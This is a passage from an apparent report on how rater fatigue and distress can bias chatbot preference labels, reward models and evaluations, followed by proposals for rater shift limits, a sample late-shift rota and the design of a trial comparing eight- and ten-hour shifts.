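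In their example, which uses invented numbers, a fifth of labels come from distressed raters, who choose the comforting answer 15 percentage points more often than they otherwise would. This raises the preference for that answer across the whole dataset from 50% to 53% and shifts the reward gap by 0.12. By the formula above, the chatbot then has a 77% chance of giving the comforting answer at λ = 0.1.

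Raters at the same firm often share managers, schedules and upsetting material, so their judgements may be correlated. If 1,000 raters work in groups of 200 and the correlation within each group is 0.1, they provide about as much evidence as 48 independent raters. This makes the average shift in their judgements harder to measure, but no larger.

Exposure to disturbing content may make raters prefer answers that validate the user, but this is a hypothesis and nobody has shown that it happens. The evidence that such content strains workers comes mainly from content moderation. The clearest test would use companies' own records to check whether raters' preference for validating answers grows with their exposure. Labels that stayed stable within sessions and over time, after allowing for changes in topics and instructions, would count against the hypothesis.

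Outsiders can test a less direct prediction, that the comforting style is strongest in replies about grief or loneliness and almost absent from replies to factual questions. The proposed pilot would give 200 prompts to three versions of Tulu 3, an open model, from successive stages of training. Because another AI model, GPT-4o, supplied preference ratings for that training, the pilot can show whether the measurements work but not whether distressed human raters caused the style.

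If a model such as GPT-4o learned a bias from human raters and is used to judge other models' answers, it could pass the bias on to those models even if no distressed person ever rated them.

### Training and evaluation

Random errors affect evaluation much as they affect training. If a new model truly wins 60% of comparisons with the old one, its measured win rate will be 57% when 15% of the labels are wrong. The better model is still ahead on average, but a narrow lead takes longer to confirm. Separating a true 52–48 result from a tie takes about 2,400 votes with perfect labels and about 4,900 with 15% errors, and a company with a release deadline might not wait to collect the extra votes.

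In an evaluation, the company reads the vote directly instead of optimising a chatbot against it, so errors that raters share don't grow as they can in training. But a small bias can still reverse a close result. Suppose attentive raters prefer model B by 51% to 49%, and A's answers are again longer in 70% of pairs. If tired raters again choose the longer answer out of habit in 10% of comparisons, A gets 0.9 × 0.49 + 0.07 = 51.1% of the votes, and the company releases the worse model.

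*Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites evidence that controlling for answer length substantially changes the order of models in published rankings based on people's votes. It also warns against simply penalising long answers, which can remove useful content.

Errors in test labels also make developers misjudge their reward models. If 15% of the test labels are wrong at random, even a perfect reward model will score only 85%. In Wu's study, 50 people recruited online agreed with the existing labels in Anthropic's dataset only 56% of the time, so a reward model with a mediocre score on such data may be more accurate than its score indicates.

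If the same tired raters label both the training data and the test data, both sets share their bias, and a reward model that has learned to favour long answers will score well for doing so. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk call this a blind spot in current evaluations. A developer that can get only some of its labels from rested raters should probably use those labels for the test set, where they could reveal a bias in the rest.

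## Setting shift limits for raters and testing them

A company that wants rested raters needs rules specific enough for a shift manager to apply, and the Working Time Directive leaves out several of the numbers needed for a rota. The company has to decide how many hours people work in a week, how much of each day they spend rating, how long they rate without stopping, how it handles nights, and which breaks it pays for. Laws for airport security staff and laboratory workers already control some of these closely, but guidance for data work mostly doesn't.

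### Weekly hours

Because the Directive's 48-hour limit is an average, it allows a run of 60-hour weeks, well into the range where the evidence of harm to health is strongest. The simplest fix is to apply the limit to every week. No study shows that 48 is the right number for label quality, and a firm could reasonably pick 45 or 50 instead. Dropping the averaging probably matters more than the exact figure.

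Existing industry standards are looser. Scale AI sells training data to AI developers, and *Scale's Business Partners Code of Conduct* limits hourly workers at its outside suppliers to 60 hours a week, including overtime, or the local legal maximum if that is lower. The code also calls for one day off in seven. The 60-hour limit has an exception for "emergency or unusual situations" and doesn't cover anyone paid by the task.

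Fairwork has a stricter standard for AI data work, at least on paper. It covers only employees, and it requires employers to keep standard hours within the national limit, or within 40 a week if the country has none. A firm in Nairobi could therefore meet the standard with Kenya's normal 52-hour week.

Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that brings together AI companies and civil-society groups, set out five guidelines in its *Data Enrichment Sourcing Guidelines* (2022). They cover a living wage, pilot projects, choosing suitable workers, instructions and communication, but none limits hours. Its draft *Data Enrichment Vendor Engagement Guidance* (2024) is a longer list of questions for developers to put to their suppliers. The questions cover how much notice workers get of extra hours and whether they can refuse a sudden increase without suffering for it. The draft also has suppliers report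 hours worked, monthly or quarterly. A final version is now available, according to the organization's *Responsible AI Starts with the Data Supply Chain*. The questions are useful, but they don't cap shift length, so a supplier could answer them all honestly and still run 12-hour shifts.

### Rating hours in a day

The Directive allows a 13-hour day but does not separately limit the hours a person spends making judgements, which probably matter most for labels. American law sets such a limit for cytology staff, who examine slides of cells under a microscope for signs of cancer.

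Under the current rule, in eCFR's *Analytic Systems*, nobody may examine more than 100 slides in 24 hours, or examine those 100 in less than an eight-hour working day. Someone who spends fewer hours on slides gets a proportionate limit:

maximum slides = hours spent examining × 100 ÷ 8

The rule allows at most 50 slides in four hours, an average of at least 4.8 minutes per slide, so it limits the pace of work as well as the amount. The rule also removes much of the reason for long shifts, because a laboratory that keeps someone at the microscope for 12 hours still gets no more than 100 slides.

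The 100-slide figure is an absolute maximum, and laboratories must not treat it as a target. A supervisor sets a personal limit for each screener, based partly on rechecking 10% of the cases the screener judged negative, and reviews it at least every six months. The limit also applies across workplaces, and the Code of Federal Regulations' *Standard; Cytotechnologist responsibilities* (1992) requires staff to record the slides they read for any other employer.

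The rule's design is much stronger than the evidence for its limit of 100 slides. Congress ordered a limit in 1988, after newspaper investigations into laboratories that paid staff by the slide and missed cancers. CAP Today's *Cytology screening limits, by the numbers* explains that the limit long predates the devices that help staff find suspicious cells. When regulators approved the first such device in 2003, they allowed 200 slides a day with it, and later 170 with a rival product. A professional society, ASCT (2012), made the same point about outdated technology in its comments on the rule. New York State's draft laboratory standards, from the Wadsworth Center (2026), would allow at most 80 gynecologic slides. Regulators would probably not have settled on so many different figures if 100 were the point at which people start to miss cancers.

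A rating firm should limit both the hours a rater works each day and the number of items they rate, and it should work out its own number. It could run a pilot to see how long careful raters take, which Partnership on AI recommends as a basis for setting pay. If a comparison takes five minutes and the firm allows six hours of rating a day, the maximum is 72 comparisons. For experts who spend three hours on one evaluation, a limit on the number of items wouldn't be suitable, so the firm would have to limit only their hours.

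Six hours is a reasonable limit to start with because the studies of radiologists and of workplace injuries suggest that the worst problems come late in long shifts, and because six hours of rating leaves room in an eight-hour day for breaks, instructions and questions. Nobody has shown that six hours is better than five or seven, so a firm should test it.

Some companies already limit daily exposure to disturbing material. Huddleston (2018) reported that YouTube was limiting its part-time moderators to four hours of disturbing videos a day. Google, which owns YouTube, has a supplier standard that limits sensitive moderation to five hours a day and requires suppliers to pay moderators for the full shift. UNI Global Union's *The People Behind the Screens*, published in June 2025, calls for limiting exposure to the most extreme content to one hour a day and five hours a week. These limits are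 meant to reduce distress, so they are of little use in deciding how long raters can do work such as comparing poems.

Contracts can also set minimum working hours. The Intercept (2020) obtained an email telling Accenture's Facebook content moderators that they would have to be "actively in production" for 6.3 hours a day, up from 5.5. The 5.5-hour requirement had also applied to a team that helped train Facebook's moderation algorithms. A manager who must get 6.3 hours from everyone has little freedom to send a tired worker home.

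### Unbroken sessions

The Directive's right to a break doesn't limit how long a session can last. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2015/1998* (2015) sets such a limit for airport security. People who screen cabin baggage by X-ray should normally review images for no more than 20 minutes at a stretch, then review none for at least 10 minutes. The same rule covers hold baggage and cargo. In each case, it applies only while images arrive in an uninterrupted flow, since screeners otherwise get pauses anyway.

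A screener can spend the ten minutes on other duties, such as searching bags, instead of resting. Over an eight-hour day, the rule allows at most 5 hours 20 minutes of image review, close to Google's limit for sensitive moderation.

Mackworth's experiments fit a limit of about 20 minutes, but the evidence from breast screening is less clear. The baggage screeners' performance in the earlier study fell mainly under high workloads, so the condition about an uninterrupted flow seems sensible. The 20-minute limit seems to have been chosen over 30 or 40 minutes more out of caution than because of a measurement.

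The airport rule is a good model for raters who search thousands of harmless posts for a rare threat, because their work is so similar to airport screening. It suits comparisons of chatbot answers less well, because stopping every 20 minutes would interrupt long tasks. A break after about 50 minutes seems reasonable there, though that is a judgement. The moderation company WebPurify requires a break every two hours, according to its *Best Practices for Mental Wellness in Content Moderation*. That is easier to schedule, but two hours is a long time to concentrate on a fast stream of images.

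### Nights

A firm can avoid arguing about whether rating is a heavy mental strain by never scheduling night shifts longer than eight hours. The Directive also entitles night and shift workers to health and safety protection suited to the nature of their work. This provision is vague, but it might support a rater's request for lighter tasks after midnight.

The Stockholm finding about consecutive nights is a reason to limit them, but it isn't strong enough to show whether the limit should be three or five. The study of nurses doesn't show whether fixed or rotating shifts are better, so a firm should probably ask for volunteers to work fixed late shifts and let them change their minds.

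States may relax the daily and weekly rest rules when someone changes shift and can't fit in the full rest, as long as the worker normally gets equivalent rest later. An employer moving a rater from nights to days could then bring them back less than 11 hours after a night shift. Lost sleep is likely to be at its worst then, so a firm that wants accurate labels shouldn't use this exception.

Understaffing can undo a sensible shift limit. A moderator in Portugal told UNI Global Union that the evening shift had more content and fewer people than the morning shift, so some staff did three or four times as much work as others. If the same happens on a rating project, the raters working at the worst time of day will also have the least time for each item.

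### Paid breaks

The Directive does not specify whether employers must pay for breaks. Under Fairwork's standard, employers follow national rules on breaks or, where none exist, give at least an hour's break for every eight hours worked. Under Google's standard, moderators of sensitive content get paid wellness breaks in addition to ordinary breaks, with more wellness breaks in proportion to any overtime.

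Moderators at Telus's operation in Turkey, who review videos for TikTok, have generous breaks by these standards. The Independent describes shifts of eight to nine hours, some of them overnight, with a 45-minute lunch and four 15-minute breaks, or 105 minutes in all. In TIME's *New Global Safety Standards Aim to Protect AI’s Most Traumatized Workers*, a Telus spokesperson says that breaks are mandatory and total at least 90 minutes in eight hours.

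Workers describe pressure not to use some of that time. Berfin Sirin Tunc, one of the TikTok moderators, told TIME about getting 150 minutes of wellness breaks a week and feeling a clock ticking throughout them. In Labor Notes' *TikTok Moderators Fight against Trauma and for a Union*, another worker said that people who use too many "well-being minutes" get marked as underperforming. A moderator in Tunisia told UNI Global Union that the only way to reach the daily target was to skip meals, rest and trips to the toilet.

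Paying for breaks won't help much if raters still have to meet the same daily target. A firm that adds an hour of breaks to an eight-hour shift should cut the target by an eighth. It could also have the software stop sending items during breaks, so that nobody gains by working through them.

### Agreements with unions

Collective agreements could fill many of these gaps, since the Directive leaves the details of breaks to them. Few cover this kind of work, and no published agreement seems to cap raters' hours. Teleperformance, a large outsourcing firm, signed a global agreement with UNI Global Union in 2022, and its content moderators in Colombia have since secured a collective agreement. UNI's account of the global agreement concerns the right to organise, not hours.

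The agreement reported in Fortune's *Google contract staff reach union deal banning keystroke monitoring* (2024) covers about 25 Accenture employees, including writers and design analysts, who work on Google's help pages. It protects remote work and restricts surveillance, which could both matter to raters, but neither provision limits shift length.

Telus told TIME that it believes it already meets all eight of UNI's proposed protocols. That may be true of the limit on extreme content. Telus estimates that under 5% of what its TikTok moderators see is disturbing, which would take up less than 24 minutes of an eight-hour shift if those videos take as long to review as others. But the protocols also call for living wages, and Tunc, who earns a little over $4 an hour, said that everybody at work owes somebody money. Outsiders can't check such claims without independent access to shift records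 and pay slips.

### A rota for a client nine hours behind

Suppose a labelling firm in an EU country on Central European Time has a client in San Francisco. Its raters can do most of the work by day, because a shift that ends at 5 p.m. local time ends at 8 a.m. in California, so the labels are ready when the client's staff arrive. The firm needs a late shift, from 6 p.m. to 2 a.m. local time, only if the client wants raters available during its own working day.

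Volunteers work this shift four times a week. One group works Monday to Thursday and the other Tuesday to Friday. Each evening starts with half an hour for instructions and questions from the day team. The raters then work seven 50-minute sessions, with a 50-minute meal break after the third and ten minutes between the others:

- three sessions from 6.30 to 9.20 p.m.
- a meal until 10.10 p.m.
- four sessions from 10.10 p.m. to 2 a.m.

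That comes to 5 hours 50 minutes of rating, or 70 comparisons at five minutes each. The firm treats these raters as night workers, which they legally are if night time under national law starts at 11 p.m.

| Control | In this rota | Legal requirement | Basis for the rota's number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weekly hours | 32 | Average of no more than 48 | Judgement |
| Shift length | 8 hours | Average of 8 for night workers; absolute limit of 8 for heavy strain | Legal requirement, applied to every shift |
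| Rest between shifts | 16 hours | 11 hours | Judgement |
| Weekly rest | 88 hours | Normally 35 hours | Judgement |
| Late shifts in a row | 4 | No specific limit | Judgement |
| Rating time per shift | 5 hours 50 minutes | None | Judgement |
| Unbroken rating | 50 minutes | None | Judgement; for rare threats, the airport rule of 20 |
| Comparisons per shift | 70 | None | Structure borrowed from cytology; number from a pilot |
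| Paid breaks | 100 minutes | A break, with its length left to agreements or national law | Borrowed from content moderation |
| Other jobs | Rater reports the hours | Unsettled | Borrowed from cytology |
| Health assessment | Before the first late shift, then regularly | Required | Legal requirement |
| Extra pay for late shifts | 25% | None in the Directive | Judgement |

With the 25% premium, 32 hours on the late shift pay as much as 40 hours on the day shift. National law may require a different premium or a longer rest. A team in Nairobi would get the European rules only if the firm wrote them into its contracts.

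Most of these limits are judgements, which is an uncomfortable basis for rules that people will have to follow. The firm can set the limits on weekly hours and nights without waiting for better evidence about label quality, because they also protect health and sleep, and it can test the other limits.

### A trial of longer and shorter shifts

The most useful trial would have the same raters work both eight-hour and ten-hour shifts. For example, 40 volunteers who normally work 40 hours a week could each work four ten-hour days a week for two weeks and five eight-hour days a week for another two, with an ordinary week in between. A random draw would decide which pattern comes first. Weekly hours and pay would be the same under both patterns, so the trial would test the effect of shift length separately from that of weekly hours.

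The software adds two gold items an hour, spread across the day and indistinguishable from ordinary work. It also repeats some of the rater's earlier items. Preference labels need both checks. A gold item must have a right answer, so it might pair a good response with one that contains a planted factual error. Only repeated items can reveal mistakes on close pairs, which have no right answer.

The number of gold labels depends on how small a difference the firm wants to detect. For two error rates p₁ and p₂, the number in each condition is roughly:

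n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

The 1.96 keeps the risk of a false alarm at 5%, and the 0.84 gives the trial an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. For a rise from 10% to 12%:

n = 7.84 × (0.090 + 0.106) ÷ 0.0004 ≈ 3,800

The firm doesn't have to write 3,800 different items, because many raters can label the same one. But the formula treats every label as independent, and labels from the same shift aren't. If someone slept badly, all that day's labels may suffer. With m gold items in a shift and a correlation of ρ between them, the trial needs more labels by a factor of:

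1 + (m − 1)ρ

A ten-hour day has 20 gold items. If ρ is 0.02, which is a guess until a pilot measures it, the factor is 1.38 and the trial needs about 5,300 gold labels in each condition. Each rater provides 160 per condition, so 34 raters would be enough and 40 would leave a margin for dropouts.

Testing the same raters on both shift patterns requires far fewer people than testing a different group on each. With separate groups, stable differences between raters would make the effect of the shift pattern harder to detect. Suppose those differences give labels from the same rater a correlation of 0.05. With 160 labels per rater, the firm would need about 9 times as many labels as it would if they were all independent, which means more than 200 raters in each group.

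A whole-day average could still miss a serious problem. Suppose the error rate is 10% for eight hours and 15% for the last two. The average for the ten-hour day is 11%, and detecting that one-point difference would take about 14,700 gold labels per condition before any adjustment. Comparing just the last two hours, at 15%, with a 10% error rate would take about 680 per condition. The firm should choose that comparison in advance. It should also start some of the eight-hour days in the early afternoon, so that at 5 p.m. some raters are in their ninth hour and others in their third. Otherwise it couldn't separate the effect of a long shift from the effect of the time of day.

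If a rater judges the same close pairs twice and makes random errors on 10% of them each time, the two judgments match 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of the time. If the second judgment comes late in the day and has a 15% error rate, they match 0.9 × 0.85 + 0.1 × 0.15 = 78% of the time. The software should swap the positions of the two responses and wait several days before repeating a pair, so that raters can't simply remember their choice. Repeating pairs won't reveal a rater who picks the longer response every time, so the firm should check separately whether the preference for longer responses grows during the shift.

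The firm could also vary session length, as in the language-testing study, by assigning half the days in each pattern to 50-minute sessions and half to 100-minute ones. Night shifts need a separate trial, with volunteers and health checks.

### How the results could mislead

Piece rates would make the trial's results hard to interpret. Tired raters paid by the piece lose money if they slow down, so they may rush instead. If the shorter shifts also cut weekly hours, raters would have to work faster to earn the same, which could make shorter shifts look worse than they are. The firm should pay by the hour during the trial and suspend speed bonuses.

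If raters can skip items, they may leave the hardest comparisons until the evening, and their errors will look like fatigue. The software should turn off skipping and assign items to people and hours at random. Practice may have the opposite effect, improving raters' work over five weeks. Randomizing the order of the shift patterns balances that out on average, but an equal number of raters should start on each pattern.

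Drop-out could hide the effect. Suppose 30 of the 40 raters have a 10% error rate on any shift, while the other ten have an 18% error rate on long days. The true average for long days is 12%. If eight of those ten quit during the long weeks, the average among the remaining raters is 10.5%, and the firm might conclude that ten-hour days are harmless. The firm should report how many people leave each shift pattern, ask them why, and count early finishes as a separate result.

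Raters will also know which pattern they are on. Someone who loves three-day weekends has a reason to concentrate harder on the long days. A trial of a few weeks can't rule out that this effort fades, or that poor sleep builds up over months.

Even if the trial finds no difference, there may still be one. With the sample calculated above, the margin of error is about 1.4 percentage points either way, so a measured difference of zero is compatible with a rise from 10% to 11.4%. The firm should decide beforehand how large a rise would justify shorter shifts, or it will be tempted to choose whichever shift length costs less.

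### Lost income

The obvious objection to a limit is that many raters need the hours. In the American survey by AWU-CWA and TechEquity, the median rater earned $15 an hour for 29 paid hours a week, or about $22,600 a year, and 86% worried about meeting their financial responsibilities. USC Story Space's *The troubling reality of content moderation* describes a Google rater named Stackhouse, whose hours were cut from 40 to 26 a week after Appen bought his employer. At the $14 an hour that raters earned after a pay rise in 2023, losing those 14 hours would mean $196 less a week.

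A shift limit that cuts raters' pay by a third could easily do more harm than the tiredness it prevents. The best solution is to stop tying pay to the amount of work completed, as in Google's standard, which requires suppliers to pay for the full shift. This would also reduce the pressure to rush. UNI Global Union found moderators who got up to half their pay from productivity bonuses, and such workers can hardly afford to take a break.

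If a firm cuts the shift from ten hours to eight and keeps the daily wage the same, each hour costs 25% more. Better labels offset part of that increase. If the error rate would have risen from 10% to 15% in the last two hours, the same amount of information costs about 19% more. The gain in quality alone therefore doesn't cover the cost of the change, and either the client would have to pay more or the firm would have to accept a lower profit.

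### Work for other platforms

Raters who reach one company's limit may continue working for another. The first company would then lose their work without making them less tired. In cytology, a limit can apply to a person across employers, but laboratories need certification and keep records that inspectors can read. Rating platforms have no shared register and little reason to create one.

A company acting alone can still ask raters how long they have worked elsewhere and how much they slept, and offer a later start with no loss of pay to anyone who reports a long day. People are more likely to answer truthfully if doing so doesn't reduce their pay. Gold items at the start of each session would help show whether raters are arriving tired. Steady hours at a decent wage also give raters less reason to look for a second job.

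### Monitoring and flexibility

To enforce a shift limit, a firm needs to record only when raters start, stop and take breaks. Raters have good reason to distrust record-keeping, but this kind doesn't require screenshots, webcams or keystroke logs. Fairwork's standard rules out such invasive monitoring unless it is strictly necessary and proportionate. Appen, a large supplier of data work, ended a screen-monitoring practice as one of 15 changes it made after engaging with Fairwork (2025). A firm could also delete the link between names and shift times once it has calculated pay and checked the limits, as far as the law on records allows.

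The objection that limits reduce flexibility is harder to answer. Many raters chose this work because they can do it around children, studies or another job, and some like working at night. Under Fairwork's standards, platforms mustn't impose schedules on self-employed workers or punish them for refusing tasks. A platform can still limit the amount of work without limiting its timing. For example, it could allow eight hours of rating in any 24 and require a pause after each session, while raters choose when to log in. Some people would still lose out, such as a parent who can work only at weekends and wants to do 12 hours each Saturday. The platform could let that person work longer if they still rated gold items accurately late in the day, much as cytology supervisors set personal limits. But it should keep an upper limit for everyone, because long hours could harm a rater's health even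 if their labels stay accurate.

### Slower delivery

Shorter rating days delay projects unless the firm hires more people. At five minutes each, 100,000 comparisons take about 8,300 hours. A hundred raters would finish in 10.4 working days at eight hours of rating a day, and in 13.9 at six. To keep the original schedule with six-hour days, the firm would need about 34 more raters, who would have to learn the guidelines first. New raters may make more mistakes than experienced ones who are slightly tired, so hiring quickly could lower quality.

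The developer has more control over this than the supplier. Runyon (2025), in *Human Layer of AI*, identifies buyers' timelines as a source of overtime pressure in data work. A developer usually knows weeks ahead that it will need ratings before a release, and under Partnership on AI's draft guidance, developers and suppliers discuss expected changes in volume in advance. Sending the first batch four days earlier would make up the delay in this example without adding any rating hours. When a deadline can't move, the developer can ask for fewer comparisons and use them for the pairs where it is least sure which answer is better.
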